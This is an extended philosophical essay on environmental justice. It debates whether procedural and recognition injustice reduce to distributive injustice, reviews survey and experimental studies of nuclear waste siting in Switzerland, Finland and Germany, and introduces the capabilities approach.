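Someone could sum up the dispute at Lake Oahe by saying that the Standing Rock Sioux have too little protection from oil spills, too little power over the lake and too little respect from the Army Corps of Engineers. On this view, every injustice is an unfair share of something, and power and respect are among the things to be shared.

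People who argue about whether procedure and recognition reduce to fair distribution often fail to separate three claims. The causal claim is that one kind of injustice tends to produce another, as when contempt for a town makes it a likely site for a landfill. The definitional claim is that one kind of injustice is a form of another, so that being shut out of a hearing is itself having an unfair share of something. The remedial claim is that correcting one kind of injustice would correct the others.

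The causal claim counts against the definitional one, because nothing causes itself. If contempt leads to landfills, the two are distinct. The causal claim also doesn't establish the remedial one, because removing a cause may not undo its effect, just as picking up a dropped match won't put out the forest fire it started.

The Australian judge Brian Preston calls inclusive and democratic procedures "a precondition for achieving distributional justice". This could mean either that bad procedures usually lead to unfair shares, or that shares are fair only if a good procedure produced them. The word "achieving" suggests the first reading, which keeps procedure and distribution separate.

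### How one injustice leads to another

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2023), in *Problematising energy justice*, adapts Gordon Walker's diagram of the causal links among distribution, procedure and recognition, and complains that many energy researchers leave these links out. People with too little money often can't afford to take part in decisions. Their poverty may also attract contempt, as in talk of the "undeserving poor". Officials who hold people in contempt may dismiss their evidence, or forget them when designing policies meant to help them. People absent from a decision lose the chance to argue for a fairer share.

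Exclusion can also lower people's standing, as it did in the town known as the Dump, where even residents came to think they didn't belong on the planning board. The links can therefore form a loop, in which each new incinerator brings more jokes, the jokes keep residents off the board, and the board approves another incinerator.

An improvement in one kind of justice doesn't spread to the others as reliably as an injury does. Wood cites Fraser's example of welfare payments, which can leave recipients with more money and less respect. People who don't count a single mother's care for her children as work see the payment as "getting something for nothing", and the policy marks her out as a scrounger. Fraser concluded that there should be "no redistribution without recognition". The environmental equivalent might be a town that accepts payment for hosting waste and becomes known as a place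 that anyone can buy.

Attempts to improve people's standing can also hurt them economically. Zurn adds that an Afrocentric school curriculum, meant to overcome contempt for black culture, may keep pupils from getting jobs if employers discriminate against applicants they can identify as black.

A remedy for one injustice can sometimes help with another. Fraser suggests that it may be easier to win economic equality for gay people than to confront the anxieties behind homophobia, and that the economic gains would make it safer for them to come out and campaign. But this tactical judgement about one case is no reason to expect that fair distribution will always bring respect.

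*The Foundations of Distributive Justice* (Morrison 2020) examines a much bolder claim, by the philosopher Paul Gomberg, about how to remedy racism in the United States. Gomberg wants everyone to do a share of the routine work, so that everyone can also learn and do skilled work. He thinks racism helps determine who gets the limited number of good jobs. If skilled work and the esteem that comes with it were no longer scarce, workers would stop competing for them, and he expects racial conflict among them to end. Morrison accepts that the reform might stop discrimination in who gets skilled work. He doubts that it would end racism elsewhere, because ideas about race have built up over centuries and now persist independently of who gets which jobs. No country has tried the reform, so neither can point to results, but Morrison's doubt is reasonable. Similarly, a region could remove every incinerator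 from A and people in C could still call it the Dump.

### The case for a single kind of justice

Dobson (1998), in *Justice and the environment*, asked whether environmental sustainability is compatible with social justice, by which he meant distributive justice. His view that all justice is distributive is more defensible than its critics allow. A complaint of injustice is usually that someone has not received what they are due, and we can ask how much each person has of almost anything they are due, including votes, seats on a board, translated documents and hours of an expert's time. Kings County, for example, distributed information unequally when it gave English speakers information that it did not give Spanish speakers.

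Rawls had a more detailed version, in which society shares out primary goods, the things people have reason to want whatever else they want. These include income, the powers that go with public offices, and what he called the social bases of self-respect. A state can provide some of the things that support self-respect, such as equal rights and a fair chance of a decent job, though it can't hand out self-respect itself. Schlosberg notes that Rawls at one point called self-respect perhaps "the main primary good".

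Fraser objects that theorists like Rawls expect a fair distribution of resources and legal rights to prevent misrecognition, which it doesn't always do. A black banker, for example, can have a fair share of both and still be unable to get a taxi. A follower of Rawls could answer that the theory covers the taxi drivers' habits, because they are among the social bases of self-respect. But that follower would then be judging customs by how they rank people, which is what Fraser wanted theorists of justice to do.

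She calls the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka the outstanding exception among distributive theorists, because he added access to an intact culture to the list of primary goods. She thinks this works for countries made up of distinct peoples but not for groups without clear boundaries who want equal standing within one society. If so, his approach should suit Standing Rock better than Kettleman City. But the tribe at Standing Rock claims authority over land and water under a treaty, and a court can't decide that claim by measuring the tribe's access to its culture.

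According to Schlosberg, the British political philosopher David Miller denies that recognition is a separate kind of justice on two grounds. First, respect is a precondition of fair distribution, since people have to count as equals before anyone will ask what share they are owed. Second, respect is part of fair procedure. The first argument is weak. A farmer needs rain to have a harvest, but a drought and a bad harvest are still different problems. The second is better, because a hearing at which the panel sneers at the witnesses is not fair. But it doesn't help Dobson, since Miller accepts procedural justice as well as distributive justice and so still has two kinds. It also covers only disrespect in official proceedings, which leaves out disrespect from a taxi driver.

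Ingrid Robeyns defended distributive theories against Fraser in *Is Nancy Fraser's critique of theories of justice justified?* (2003). She argued that Fraser's criticism does not apply to Amartya Sen's theory, which is concerned with what people are really able to do and be, not just what they own. Fraser herself mentions that Sen counts being able "to appear in public without shame". Such a theory can account for what happens to the banker, but only because it widens the idea of a share to include the effects of how other people treat him.

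### Can a state share out respect?

Young argues against all such theories that recognition is a relationship and a social norm, which a state can't hand out like housing assistance. Schlosberg adopts this argument. A legislature can give A a seat on the planning board, but it can't give A's residents the respect of their neighbours, which depends on how people in B and C talk and behave when no official is present.

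A defender of distribution can say that relationships can be distributed too. A vote is worth something only in relation to other people's votes, yet we still say that a country distributes votes unequally. One could also count how often shopkeepers in C are rude to customers from each town. But if anything that varies from person to person counts as a distribution, the claim that all justice is distributive is true only by definition. Fraser calls this kind of reduction a tautology. She adds that it can do harm, because theorists who equate distribution and recognition may not notice when the two conflict, as they do over welfare payments.

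Young's point matters more for remedies. A government usually evens out the supply of a good by taking some from those who have more. The people of C have a higher rank, not a surplus of respect that the region could transfer to A. If the region managed to end the ranking, nobody would have that higher rank.

Schlosberg adds an argument that seems weaker. Theorists like Rawls and Miller assume recognition at the start, because they work out fair shares among people who already count as equals. He argues that they therefore can't treat recognition as one of the things to be shared out.

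This argument fails logically, because something can be necessary at the start of a process and also result from it. Schools need literate teachers and produce literate pupils, and Swiss men could give women the vote in 1971 only because men already had it. Schlosberg reports that Rawls described self-respect as both a precondition and a result of his principles. Schlosberg also grants that states can distribute some recognition, for example by extending the vote.

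The argument also conflates two meanings of recognition. One is Rawls's assumption that everyone's interests count equally when we work out what justice requires. This assumption is about what people are owed, so it holds for the residents of Kettleman City however the county treats them. The other is the respect that a just society would give them, which they may not have yet. We can consistently say that people deserve respect and that institutions should ensure they get it.

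Part of the argument survives, because somebody has to decide whose risk to count before anyone can share it out fairly. People left out at that stage are missing from the calculation altogether, rather than assigned a small share. At Lake Oahe, the Corps could have assessed everyone inside its half-mile circle perfectly and still learned nothing about the Sioux. A distributive theorist can rightly say that the correct principle covers everyone a spill might reach. But someone would have to ask who was missing to find the omission, because studying the shares of the people inside the circle would not reveal it.

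### Honneth's reduction in the other direction

Honneth thinks that distribution reduces to recognition. *Nancy Fraser's Integrated Theory of Justice* (Lovell, 2007) calls this position monist because it has a single basic category. On this view, nurses who strike for better pay are disputing how much their society values nursing.

He also takes from the American philosopher John Dewey a political reason for caring about who does which work. People who solve problems together at work learn to cooperate and find that others value what they contribute, which makes them readier to take part in politics. A society that gives such work to only some of its members therefore deprives the rest of esteem and of practice in democracy. Even for readers who reject the reduction, this is a useful account of how unfair shares of work could produce procedural and recognition injustice.

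Honneth's theory would suggest that, of the three towns, A gets the incinerator because the region thinks little of the people who live there. That may be true, but A's land could also be cheap because a mine closed, and then a company looking for cheap land would choose A even if it thought highly of miners.

Fraser's reply has the same form. Wages depend partly on esteem, but also on the supply of labour, the cost of credit, exchange rates and how easily a firm can move somewhere cheaper. Changing a society's values won't control the other factors, and theorists who get the cause wrong may recommend the wrong remedy. Ohlström, Solinas and Voirol (2010), in *Redistribuzione o riconoscimento?*, make the same point about her two examples, arguing that more money would not protect the banker and more esteem would not get the laid-off factory worker his job back.

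Honneth could retreat to the claim that every economy depends on some shared values, such as the belief that people should keep their contracts. Zurn thinks this would correct the theory's description of the economy but leave it too abstract to provide the bolder version's clear guidance on what to change. The dispute is also partly verbal because, as Thompson observes, Fraser uses "recognition" in a narrower sense than Honneth does.

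Fraser calls her position perspectival dualism. As Smith explains, the distinction between distribution and recognition is a tool for analysis, and one can look at any practice from both points of view. For example, one can ask whether the town's share of the incinerator tax in Kings County was fair, or why the county's leaders didn't think the town had a special claim to the money. Fraser doesn't divide society into an economy, where distribution matters, and a culture, where recognition matters.

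She concedes in a footnote that someone may yet achieve a real reduction. Such a theory would have to account for societies in which wealth and status do not always go together, and its principles would have to be acceptable to people with different ideas of a good life.

### Young's objection to two categories

Young agreed with Fraser that justice is more than distribution, but argued in "Unruly Categories", a 1997 essay later published in Portuguese as *Categorias desajustadas* (Young 2009), that two categories were too few. She had earlier distinguished five forms of oppression: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. Fraser had sorted the first three under distribution and the other two under recognition. Young objected that Fraser gave no reason for this, and that powerlessness, as Young had described it, involved a lack of respect as well as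 a person's place in the division of labour.

Young preferred to judge institutions by four questions: who gets which goods, who does which work, who has the power to decide, and whether the society's cultural meanings support everyone's self-respect. She argued that the division of labour and the power to decide, like culture, cannot be reduced to the distribution of goods, because they are part of the setting in which goods are distributed. One of her examples was the siting of hazardous facilities, and she cited her work with Hunold in support.

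At the time, Fraser treated political institutions as partly economic and partly cultural. When she later added a political dimension to her theory, she accepted much of what Young had asked for on this point.

Young also rejected Fraser's view that antiracists face a dilemma because they have to abolish race as a basis for dividing up jobs but also want to affirm black identity. Young replied that people who affirm black culture are usually seeking economic and political equality by resisting the idea that race is natural. Zurn (2004), in *Group Balkanization or Societal Homogenization*, likewise argues that the tension Fraser saw does not match the division between recognition and redistribution. Young is probably right about this dilemma, though the stigma attached to welfare shows that remedies sometimes conflict.

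Young's essay only partly supports Schlosberg. She thought that for most of the movements Fraser discussed, recognition was mainly a means to material and political equality, although indigenous movements also sought it for its own sake. This is consistent with her claim that culture needs its own category, because a means can be different from its end. But it doesn't settle whether misrecognition would still be unjust if it caused no further harm.

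### Eight combinations

If distribution, procedure and recognition are distinct, each should be able to fail while the other two are satisfied. One way to test this is to look for such cases. Each dimension can be satisfied or not, which gives eight combinations. The table illustrates them with the three towns and their incinerator. "Distribution" here means shares of risk and money.

| Distribution | Procedure | Recognition | Case |
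|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Met | Met | The towns jointly choose C, which makes the most waste, and pay to clean up A |
| Violated | Met | Met | A fair and respectful process picks A because of a hidden error in the pollution data |
| Met | Violated | Met | A governor sends the plant to C and cleans up A by decree, consulting nobody in any town |
| Met | Met | Violated | A has clean air and real influence on the board, but taxis and clubs in C turn its residents away |
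| Violated | Violated | Met | A governor who thinks equally well of all three towns puts the plant in A by decree to save money |
| Violated | Met | Violated | A gets notice, experts and an appeal, but an old law allows dirtier air in "established waste areas" |
| Met | Violated | Violated | A governor spares A the plant but thinks its residents too ignorant to consult |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Officials put every plant in A without notice, because they think of it as the place for waste |

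Only distribution fails if the planners listened to everyone and answered every objection, but a faulty instrument showed A's air as the cleanest of the three when it was the dirtiest. The result is like convicting an innocent person after a proper trial. The residents need the plant moved or their air cleaned, and an apology or a better-run meeting would not help them much. Fraser's laid-off factory worker is in a similar position.

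If the governor imposes fair shares by decree, only procedure fails. He is not prejudiced against anyone, but he has not consulted the people affected. In Fraser's electoral example, where each district elects a single member by simple majority, a permanent minority may never win a seat, even if its members are neither poor nor despised.

Schlosberg considers, on behalf of distributive theorists, the claim that communities with equal risks would stop demanding recognition. He replies with the causal argument that equal risks will never come about without recognition. The decree allows a more direct answer, because the distribution is now fair and the residents still have a complaint, though it is about procedure.

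The decree is less clearly free of misrecognition. Honneth would say that a governor who doesn't consult adults about their own town fails to respect them as people who can make decisions. On Fraser's status model, the decree doesn't rank the towns, since the governor ignores all three equally. So procedure and recognition are easier to separate on Fraser's model than on Honneth's.

When only recognition fails, A's residents are in the same position as the banker. Their complaint doesn't depend on any harm to their health or influence.

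The two rows that combine a fair procedure with misrecognition are the least plausible, because people who despise their neighbours seldom listen to them fairly. One could also say that a fair procedure would have let A's residents challenge the old law itself. Miller's argument is strongest here. But two wrongs can be distinct even if they usually occur together. Fraser thinks that virtually every oppressed group suffers both maldistribution and misrecognition, yet she still holds that each wrong needs its own remedy.

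### Calling the decree a maldistribution of power

Someone who believes that all justice is distributive will say that the table leaves out one good, which is power. The governor has all of it and the residents have none, so the shares under the decree are not fair after all. The case can be described this way, but the description is useful only if someone who relied on it would know what to do.

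None of the residents of the three towns has any power, so their power is already equal. Power is unequal if the comparison includes the governor, but the region could give everyone the same chance of it by choosing a new governor every year by lot from its 65,000 people. In any one year, everyone except the governor would still have as little say as before. The region could also abolish the office and pick every site by lottery, which would make everyone equally powerless. A lottery can be a good way to choose between two suitable sites, but it uses no evidence about which sites are suitable.

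Describing power as one good among several also suggests that another good could make up for a shortage of it. The governor might then give every resident $500 and announce that their total share was now fair.

A careful distributive theorist can block these moves. She can insist on counting power separately from money, as one must count cancer risk separately from revenue to be sure of keeping the incinerator out of A. She can also say that the residents need things more specific than power, such as timely notice, a hearing before the decision, an answer to their objections and an appeal. Her advice would then be good, but she would have taken it from a theory of fair procedure, and calling these things shares would have added nothing to it.

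Procedure is still easier than recognition to restate as a matter of distribution. A government can hand out votes, seats and money for experts, and doing so is often the right remedy. If the region treated the drivers' refusal to pick up people from A as an unfair share of transport, it could correct the shares by giving each of those people a free car. They would get home, but the drivers would go on refusing them, and people in C might resent the cars as others resent welfare payments. Taking away the licence of any driver who turned down a passenger for coming from the Dump would be cheaper and would address the refusal more directly.

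## What experiments and surveys show about fair siting decisions

Invented cases can show that distribution, procedure and recognition are grounds for separate complaints, but not which of these complaints people would make about a real project, or how strongly. Psychologists and economists have tried to find out, often by asking people about nuclear waste, which every country with reactors has to put somewhere and few towns want.

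### The fair process effect

In the early 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran experiments on how people react to different kinds of trial. In one, students playing a business game were accused of spying on a rival firm. Some had lawyers who argued for each side, while others had a court that did all the investigating itself. The students with lawyers were more satisfied with the verdict, even when it went against them.

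People who think a procedure was fair are more willing to accept its result, even if they dislike it. Psychologists call this the fair process effect. Krütli, Stauffacher and colleagues (2012) write in *The Process Matters* that people will give up control over a decision if they can be sure of having a say in the process. Many researchers have replicated Thibaut and Walker's findings, mostly in workplaces.

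The effect can occur even when people's opinions don't change the decision. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set them a work target, some gave it afterwards, and some never gave it. Those who gave it before thought the procedure fairest, but those who gave it afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never did. An official who has already picked a site could therefore gain some acceptance by holding a hearing. Denk suspects the German repository search works this way.

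### Ranking eleven ways to choose a site

Krütli and colleagues tested whether procedure matters as much when the decision is about nuclear waste. In 2008 and 2009 they ran three studies in German-speaking Switzerland, the first with 53 respondents (mostly students in Zurich), the second with 56 people from outside academia (average age 49), and the third with 83 trainee teachers. Each person read 11 short descriptions of how Switzerland might choose a repository site and ranked them by preference.

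The descriptions varied in procedure, distribution and outcome. The procedure ranged from one with no binding rules and little information for the public to one with clear rules, open information, active participation and money for independent experts. The site went to the least populated region (which the researchers labelled "unjust"), to a region that volunteered in return for payment ("mid-just"), or to the region that best met a set of criteria such as jobs, ecology and electricity use ("just"). In the worst outcome, the waste stayed above ground and Switzerland built new nuclear plants. In the best, it built the repository and did not replace its old plants.

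The researchers turned the rankings into weights using conjoint analysis, a method common in market research. For example, a shopper's ranking of several phones can reveal how much battery life she would give up for a better camera. The method assumes that an option's appeal is the sum of separate scores for its features, and a computer finds the scores that best reproduce the ranking. A feature's weight is the gap between its highest and lowest scores, as a share of all the features' gaps added together. In the third study, the starting score was 5.17. A fair procedure added 1.83 and an unfair one subtracted 1.88, a gap of 3.71. The gap between the best and worst distribution rules was only 0.93.

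| Study | Respondents | Outcome | Procedure | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 56 | 48% | 34% | 18% |
| 3 | 83 | 28% | 45% | 27% |

Procedure had the largest weight only in the third study. In the first two, a fair procedure raised a description's score more than anything else did, and descriptions with a fair procedure scored highest, but the bad outcome lowered scores even more. The outcomes in those two studies also mentioned renewable energy and imported electricity. The researchers removed these mentions for the third study, where a fair procedure combined with the worst version of everything else scored 5.97, while an unfair procedure combined with the best version of everything else scored 4.23.

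The study's design made it likely that distribution would appear to be of minor importance, as the researchers concluded. A repository can't be divided equally among regions, so every description put the waste in a single region. In a conjoint experiment, the weight of an attribute depends on how much its options differ. A car maker that tested only prices between $20,000 and $20,100 would find that buyers hardly cared about price. Distribution might have had a much larger weight if a description had named the respondent's own village.

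The respondents may also have cared about distribution but disagreed about what was fair. Calculating the third study's weights from the average scores gives procedure about 65 per cent and distribution about 16 per cent, instead of the published 45 and 27. This is probably because the software calculates each person's weights before averaging them. People who want opposite rules cancel each other out in the average scores, but their individual weights still reflect how much the choice of rule mattered to them. The researchers also chose the label "unjust" themselves. In an earlier Swiss survey of 2,368 people, the most popular rule was to choose the least populated region, and in the second study this rule scored better than paying volunteers.

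These weights come from what people preferred, which may differ from what they thought fair. The researchers also asked some respondents to rate a few descriptions for fairness. In the second study, a description with a fair procedure and a just rule scored 4.06 out of 6, against 1.77 for one with an unfair procedure and an unjust rule. But both features changed at once, so their effects on the ratings can't be separated.

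The features did not include recognition. The researchers mention respect only as something later studies of procedure might examine, and Miller would also place it roughly under procedure.

### When people have more to lose

None of the three studies tested whether people would answer the same way if their own region were a candidate. Krütli and colleagues expected people in candidate regions to care more about the outcome, and cited research by Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist suggesting that fair procedure may matter little to people with a strong stake in an environmental risk.

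Moral conviction may weaken the effect too. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen surveyed Americans during the 2000 dispute over Elián González, a six-year-old Cuban boy whom federal agents took from his relatives in Miami to return him to his father. People with strong moral convictions about where the boy belonged judged the fairness of what happened mainly by whether they got the result they wanted, and little by how fair they had thought the procedure was beforehand.

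The fair process effect may therefore be weakest in the disputes where officials most want to rely on it. A Lakota elder who believes that oil under Lake Oahe desecrates the water is unlikely to accept the pipeline just because the Army Corps of Engineers ran a better consultation. The Corps still owes her a better consultation, but for reasons other than winning her agreement.

Vilhunen, Kojo and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of justice influencing community acceptance of spent nuclear fuel disposal*, surveyed 454 residents in and around two Finnish municipalities, Eurajoki and Pyhäjoki, in the winter of 2016–17. The power company Fennovoima had named both as possible sites for its spent nuclear fuel without asking either for consent. Eurajoki had hosted reactors since 1979 and was already getting Finland's first repository. Pyhäjoki had only recently agreed to host Fennovoima's planned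 reactor. In Pyhäjoki, 55 per cent of respondents thought building this reactor was ethically justified, but only 14 per cent would accept its waste. In Eurajoki, 17 per cent would accept it.

The researchers then measured how closely each opinion correlated with accepting the repository, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no link. In Pyhäjoki the strongest link was with distribution. People who thought it wrong for the neighbours to bear the risk while others used most of the electricity were much more likely to oppose the repository, with a correlation of 0.528 in strength. The links with questions about procedure, such as whether people had received enough information, were between 0.32 and 0.38. In Eurajoki the link with information was stronger than the link with distribution, at 0.380 compared with 0.262.

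This is some evidence that distribution matters more to people who might have to live with the waste than the Swiss rankings suggest. But someone who already opposes a repository for another reason, such as fear of radiation, will readily agree that it's wrong to put the risk on the people nearby. We can't tell from the correlation whether the sense of unfairness caused the opposition or followed from it.

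One of the survey's questions on procedure was whether decision-makers take enough account of disadvantaged people's views. That could equally be a question about recognition, so we can't use this survey to separate procedure from recognition.

### Offering money in Wolfenschiessen

A 1993 survey in Wolfenschiessen, the Swiss village chosen to host the Wellenberg nuclear waste repository, found that people were less willing to accept the waste when offered money. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents whether they would accept the repository, and 50.8 per cent said yes. When they asked the same people to suppose that the Swiss parliament would compensate every resident, only 24.6 per cent still said yes, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013). In a second survey, of 206 residents, the offer reduced support from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent. Support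 did not depend on how much money was offered.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explained this as crowding-out, where payment displaces a motive people already had. Someone may accept a repository as a duty to the country, since the waste has to go somewhere, but feel no such duty once they are offered money for it. A related explanation is that people saw the offer as a bribe and resented it.

People may also have seen the money as a warning, reasoning that nobody would offer so much for hosting something safe. Few respondents made this connection when Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked about it, though people don't always know why they have changed their minds. Respondents may instead have been bargaining for more, but that seems less likely, because almost nobody who had refused the first offer accepted a higher one.

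A simpler possibility is that people said yes too readily the first time. Saying yes to a stranger's question doesn't commit them to anything, and being asked again may make them think harder. A control group that was asked the question twice without any mention of money would have helped to rule this out.

The votes in Wolfenschiessen also make the survey result harder to interpret. Most voters there backed the repository in both 1995 and 2002, so the prospect of payment did not prevent a majority in favour. The campaign may have persuaded them, or the people who voted may have differed from those who answered the survey.

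By contrast, the more recent *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (2022) finds that economic incentives reduce opposition. It attributes that opposition partly to free-riding, meaning that people accept the benefits of nuclear energy but not the burdens. So compensation may not always backfire, and people who turn it down may not think it unjust, just as someone may refuse money for a kidney without thinking that the offer wronged them.

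Lotteries are another way to avoid bargaining over a price. In *Fairness and competence in democratic decisions*, Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey (1997) found that people accept a lottery for siting nuclear waste only if it chooses among efficient options. Such people might accept a draw between towns B and C, but not one that could pick any place on the map.

### Recognition and science in Germany

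In *Is It All about a Science-Informed Decision?*, Schwarz (2022) surveyed people about the German repository search, asking how far they agreed with statements on procedure, distribution and recognition. Between 666 and 687 people answered each pair of questions about procedure that Schwarz compared. Of the sample, 44.3 per cent were ordinary citizens, 14.2 per cent worked for the company running the search, 12.6 per cent represented local authorities and 10.1 per cent were scientists. Nearly half were in an area still under consideration. The sample was not random, so it can't represent Germany as a whole.

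Respondents agreed most strongly that science should inform the choice of site. Most did not approve of choosing the place with the fewest people, sending the waste to regions that had gained from nuclear power, or exempting regions that already had a lot of pollution. Their answers changed when the questions became more specific. Shown simple maps of possible sites, they tended to favour places near existing nuclear facilities, although many had rejected past benefit as a reason for such regions to host the waste. Schwarz suggests they wanted to avoid transporting it. They agreed that future generations should count, but were divided on whether this meant sealing the repository or keeping it open so that later generations could remove the waste.

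Schwarz found that people who wanted a transparent process nearly always wanted a comprehensible one too (correlation 0.911), and usually wanted participation. Wanting transparency was almost unrelated to wanting everyone to have equal influence (correlation 0.003). It seems that people can value openness and a voice without expecting an equal share of power. If nearly everyone wanted transparency, though, their answers to that question would reveal little about how their views differed.

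Schwarz concludes that treating one dimension of justice as a substitute for another is "too reductive". That may be true, but respondents' agreement with a list of statements is weak support for it, because they could endorse transparency, compensation and respect for lay knowledge without having to choose between them. The Swiss rankings did force people to choose, but recognition was not one of the options.

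The survey's measure of recognition is also open to question. In the journal's published reviews, one reviewer thought that equal treatment and access to independent studies, which Schwarz had placed under recognition, looked more like matters of procedure. Another doubted that a scientific basis for the decision was an aspect of justice at all. Respondents may have wanted science simply because they wanted a safe site. If so, their strongest preference, for a scientific basis, is weak evidence of whose standing they thought the search should respect.

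### Feeling fairly treated

All these studies measure what people prefer, accept or think fair, which can differ from what is fair. A survey of the town known as the Dump would find its residents content with another incinerator, even though Fraser would say that the region had wronged them. Conversely, people who lose a dispute over something sacred to them may call a careful procedure unfair because of the outcome.

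The Swiss weights also don't show how much of one kind of justice makes up for a lack of another. The 45 per cent for procedure describes how 83 trainee teachers ranked a particular set of descriptions. A planner who treated it as a measure of what justice requires might wrongly conclude that an excellent hearing entitled the region to build in A again.

The evidence is more useful for testing claims about what people care about, such as the claim that residents want a fair procedure only because it tends to get them a better deal. Krütli's respondents preferred a fair procedure even when the outcome and the rule for choosing the site were the same and the candidate regions were similarly safe. Perhaps they didn't quite believe that a bad procedure would find an equally safe site. If they did believe it, they valued the procedure for its own sake.

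A similar experiment could test recognition. Researchers could show residents of candidate regions two letters announcing the same site after the same hearing, with the same risk and compensation. One letter would say that the region's rock was the most suitable, and the other would add that its people were used to living with waste. If residents objected more to the second letter, that would suggest they cared about their standing as well as the risk and the hearing. Researchers would still need an argument like Fraser's or Honneth's to show that the second letter had wronged residents.

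## Capabilities as an added dimension

The surveys on nuclear waste asked people about shares of risk, money and influence. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thinks shares are the wrong thing to compare, because two people with the same share can lead very different lives. In his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?" he imagined two people with equal resources, one of whom is disabled. She has to spend much of her money on a wheelchair, and she still can't go anywhere the wheelchair can't.

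Sen didn't think making them equally happy would be fair either. If she is cheerful by nature and the other person is hard to please, equal happiness would mean taking money from her. He also observed that deprived people tend to lower their expectations to cope, as the residents of the Dump may have done.

### What people can do with what they have

Sen proposed comparing people's capabilities, which are their real opportunities to do or be something valuable, such as being healthy. A functioning is a capability that someone has realised. For example, a person who fasts and a person who starves both go hungry, but only the person fasting had the opportunity to eat.

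A legal right to do something doesn't by itself give a person the capability to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no transport. Similarly, Kettleman City's Spanish speakers were legally free to attend a hearing, but it was 35 miles away and in a language they couldn't follow.

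How much capability a person gets from a resource depends on what Sen called conversion factors. A bicycle gives a woman mobility if she has learned to ride (a personal factor), her society lets women cycle (a social factor) and the roads are decent (an environmental factor). Climate and pollution are also environmental factors. Countries, too, differ in what they get from their resources. Fleck (2013), in *Sobre os conceitos de justiça e liberdade*, repeats Sen's comparison of Brazil and Sri Lanka in 1994, when Brazil's income per head was almost five times as high but Sri Lankans could expect to live longer.

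The philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned the approach into a partial theory of justice. She lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that every government should guarantee its citizens a minimum level of each.

### Two households in one heat wave

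Suppose a heat wave keeps a city at 38°C for a week. A healthy couple in their thirties live in a shaded, insulated flat that reaches 30°C, which is unpleasant but safe for them. A 78-year-old widower with heart failure lives in a flat directly under the roof, which is flat, and his home reaches 36°C. His doctor has told him to keep it at 26°C. Each household has air conditioning, which costs a dollar a day per degree of cooling, and $12 a day left after rent and food.

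The couple can stay safe for free, while the widower has to pay $10 a day, $6 because of his building and $4 because of his age and illness. A researcher who compared the two households' outdoor heat or spare income would find them equal.

Now suppose the widower has only $6 to spare. He can cool the flat to 30°C, which would be safe for the couple but not for him, or he can cool it to 26°C and fall behind on the rent. He can keep cool or pay his rent, but not both, so an investigator who checked each capability separately would miss the problem.

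The philosopher Jonathan Wolff says that people's opportunities depend on their internal resources, their external resources, and the social and material structure around them. He says a government often has to choose which of these to change. Here the city could improve the widower's medical care, give him money or insulate the roof. A grant of $4 a day to every household would be just enough for him to cool his flat to 26°C, though the couple would receive it too. Insulation that brought his flat down to 30°C would cut his bill to $4. It would also help his neighbours, and he wouldn't have to prove to an official that he was frail.

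### Why Schlosberg added capabilities

In *Defining Environmental Justice* (2007), Schlosberg added capabilities to the three dimensions he had defended in 2004. Schlosberg (2011) writes that environmental justice, both as a movement and as an idea, is partly about how individuals and communities function. This fits how people often talk about pollution. They might say that a family has stopped fishing, which a table of mercury levels would not show.

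*Climate Justice and Capabilities* (2012) uses the capabilities approach to criticise proposals that would give everyone an equal allowance of greenhouse gas emissions. A unit of carbon meets more of a person's needs in a mild climate than in a harsh one. The paper calls for governments to map which capabilities a changing climate threatens in each place, with residents helping to draw the map and decide what to protect first.

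Schlosberg had already extended the idea from persons to communities in work with David Carruthers. Their paper *Indigenous Struggles, Environmental Justice, and Community Capabilities* (2010) argues from cases in the United States and Chile that indigenous campaigners are defending their communities' ability to function and to pass on their culture. In the American case, a ski resort on the San Francisco Peaks in Arizona, a mountain that 13 indigenous nations hold sacred, wanted to make snow from treated sewage. A federal appeals court allowed it in 2008, reasoning that the snow would affect how worshippers felt about the mountain but would not physically affect any plants, springs, shrines or ceremonies.

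Navajo healers gather medicinal plants on the Peaks, and they said the sewage would contaminate the plants. On a capabilities account, the healers were losing the ability to heal people, which is a more serious complaint than hurt feelings. But the court could reply that nobody was stopping them from holding the ceremonies. Whether they still had the capability depends on whether a ceremony using plants exposed to the sewage is valid, and the healers and the judges disagreed about whose view of that should count.

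### The environment as a precondition

The political theorist Breena Holland argued in 2008 that a functioning environment is a "meta-capability", because all the capabilities on Nussbaum's list depend on it. Health depends on clean water, and affiliation depends on the environment too. Schlosberg's example is Hurricane Katrina, which broke up neighbourhoods in New Orleans. For Holland, the ecological conditions of justice are met as long as ecosystems can keep everyone above Nussbaum's minimum levels of these capabilities.

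Being able to pollute is also a capability, and some people's use of it damages other people's capabilities. *Ecology and the Limits of Justice* (Holland, 2008) illustrates this with a 1993 cholera outbreak that resulted from damage to aquatic ecosystems. Holland proposes "capability ceilings", which would limit what some people may do in order to keep others above the minimum.

A stable climate is more like an environmental conversion factor that everybody shares than something a person can do or be. Holland's term expresses the climate's priority, since a government that gave up a stable climate to pay for better schools would eventually lose the schools as well. This argument is persuasive for the climate as a whole, but less so for a single wetland, which a town might drain without anyone falling below a minimum. Brackel (2021), in *Continuous Negotiation in Climate Adaptation*, also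 raises the problem of co-evolution. If a society and its environment keep changing each other, a minimum that planners set today may not suit either in thirty years.

A similar idea has since entered international law. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice called a clean, healthy and sustainable environment a precondition for many human rights, including the rights to life and health. The court did not use the language of capabilities, but capabilities and human rights are close enough that philosophers work on them together, as Philips (2025) does in *Capabilities and human rights*.

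### Living under a risk

Wolff and the political theorist Avner de-Shalit think it also matters how secure a functioning is. In *Disadvantage* (2007), they argued that people need genuine opportunities for secure functionings. In *On Fertile Functionings*, de-Shalit and Wolff (2013) explain that people want to be able to sustain what they have and to be free of the worry that comes with continuing risk. So a person who lives with a risk can be disadvantaged even if the harm never happens.

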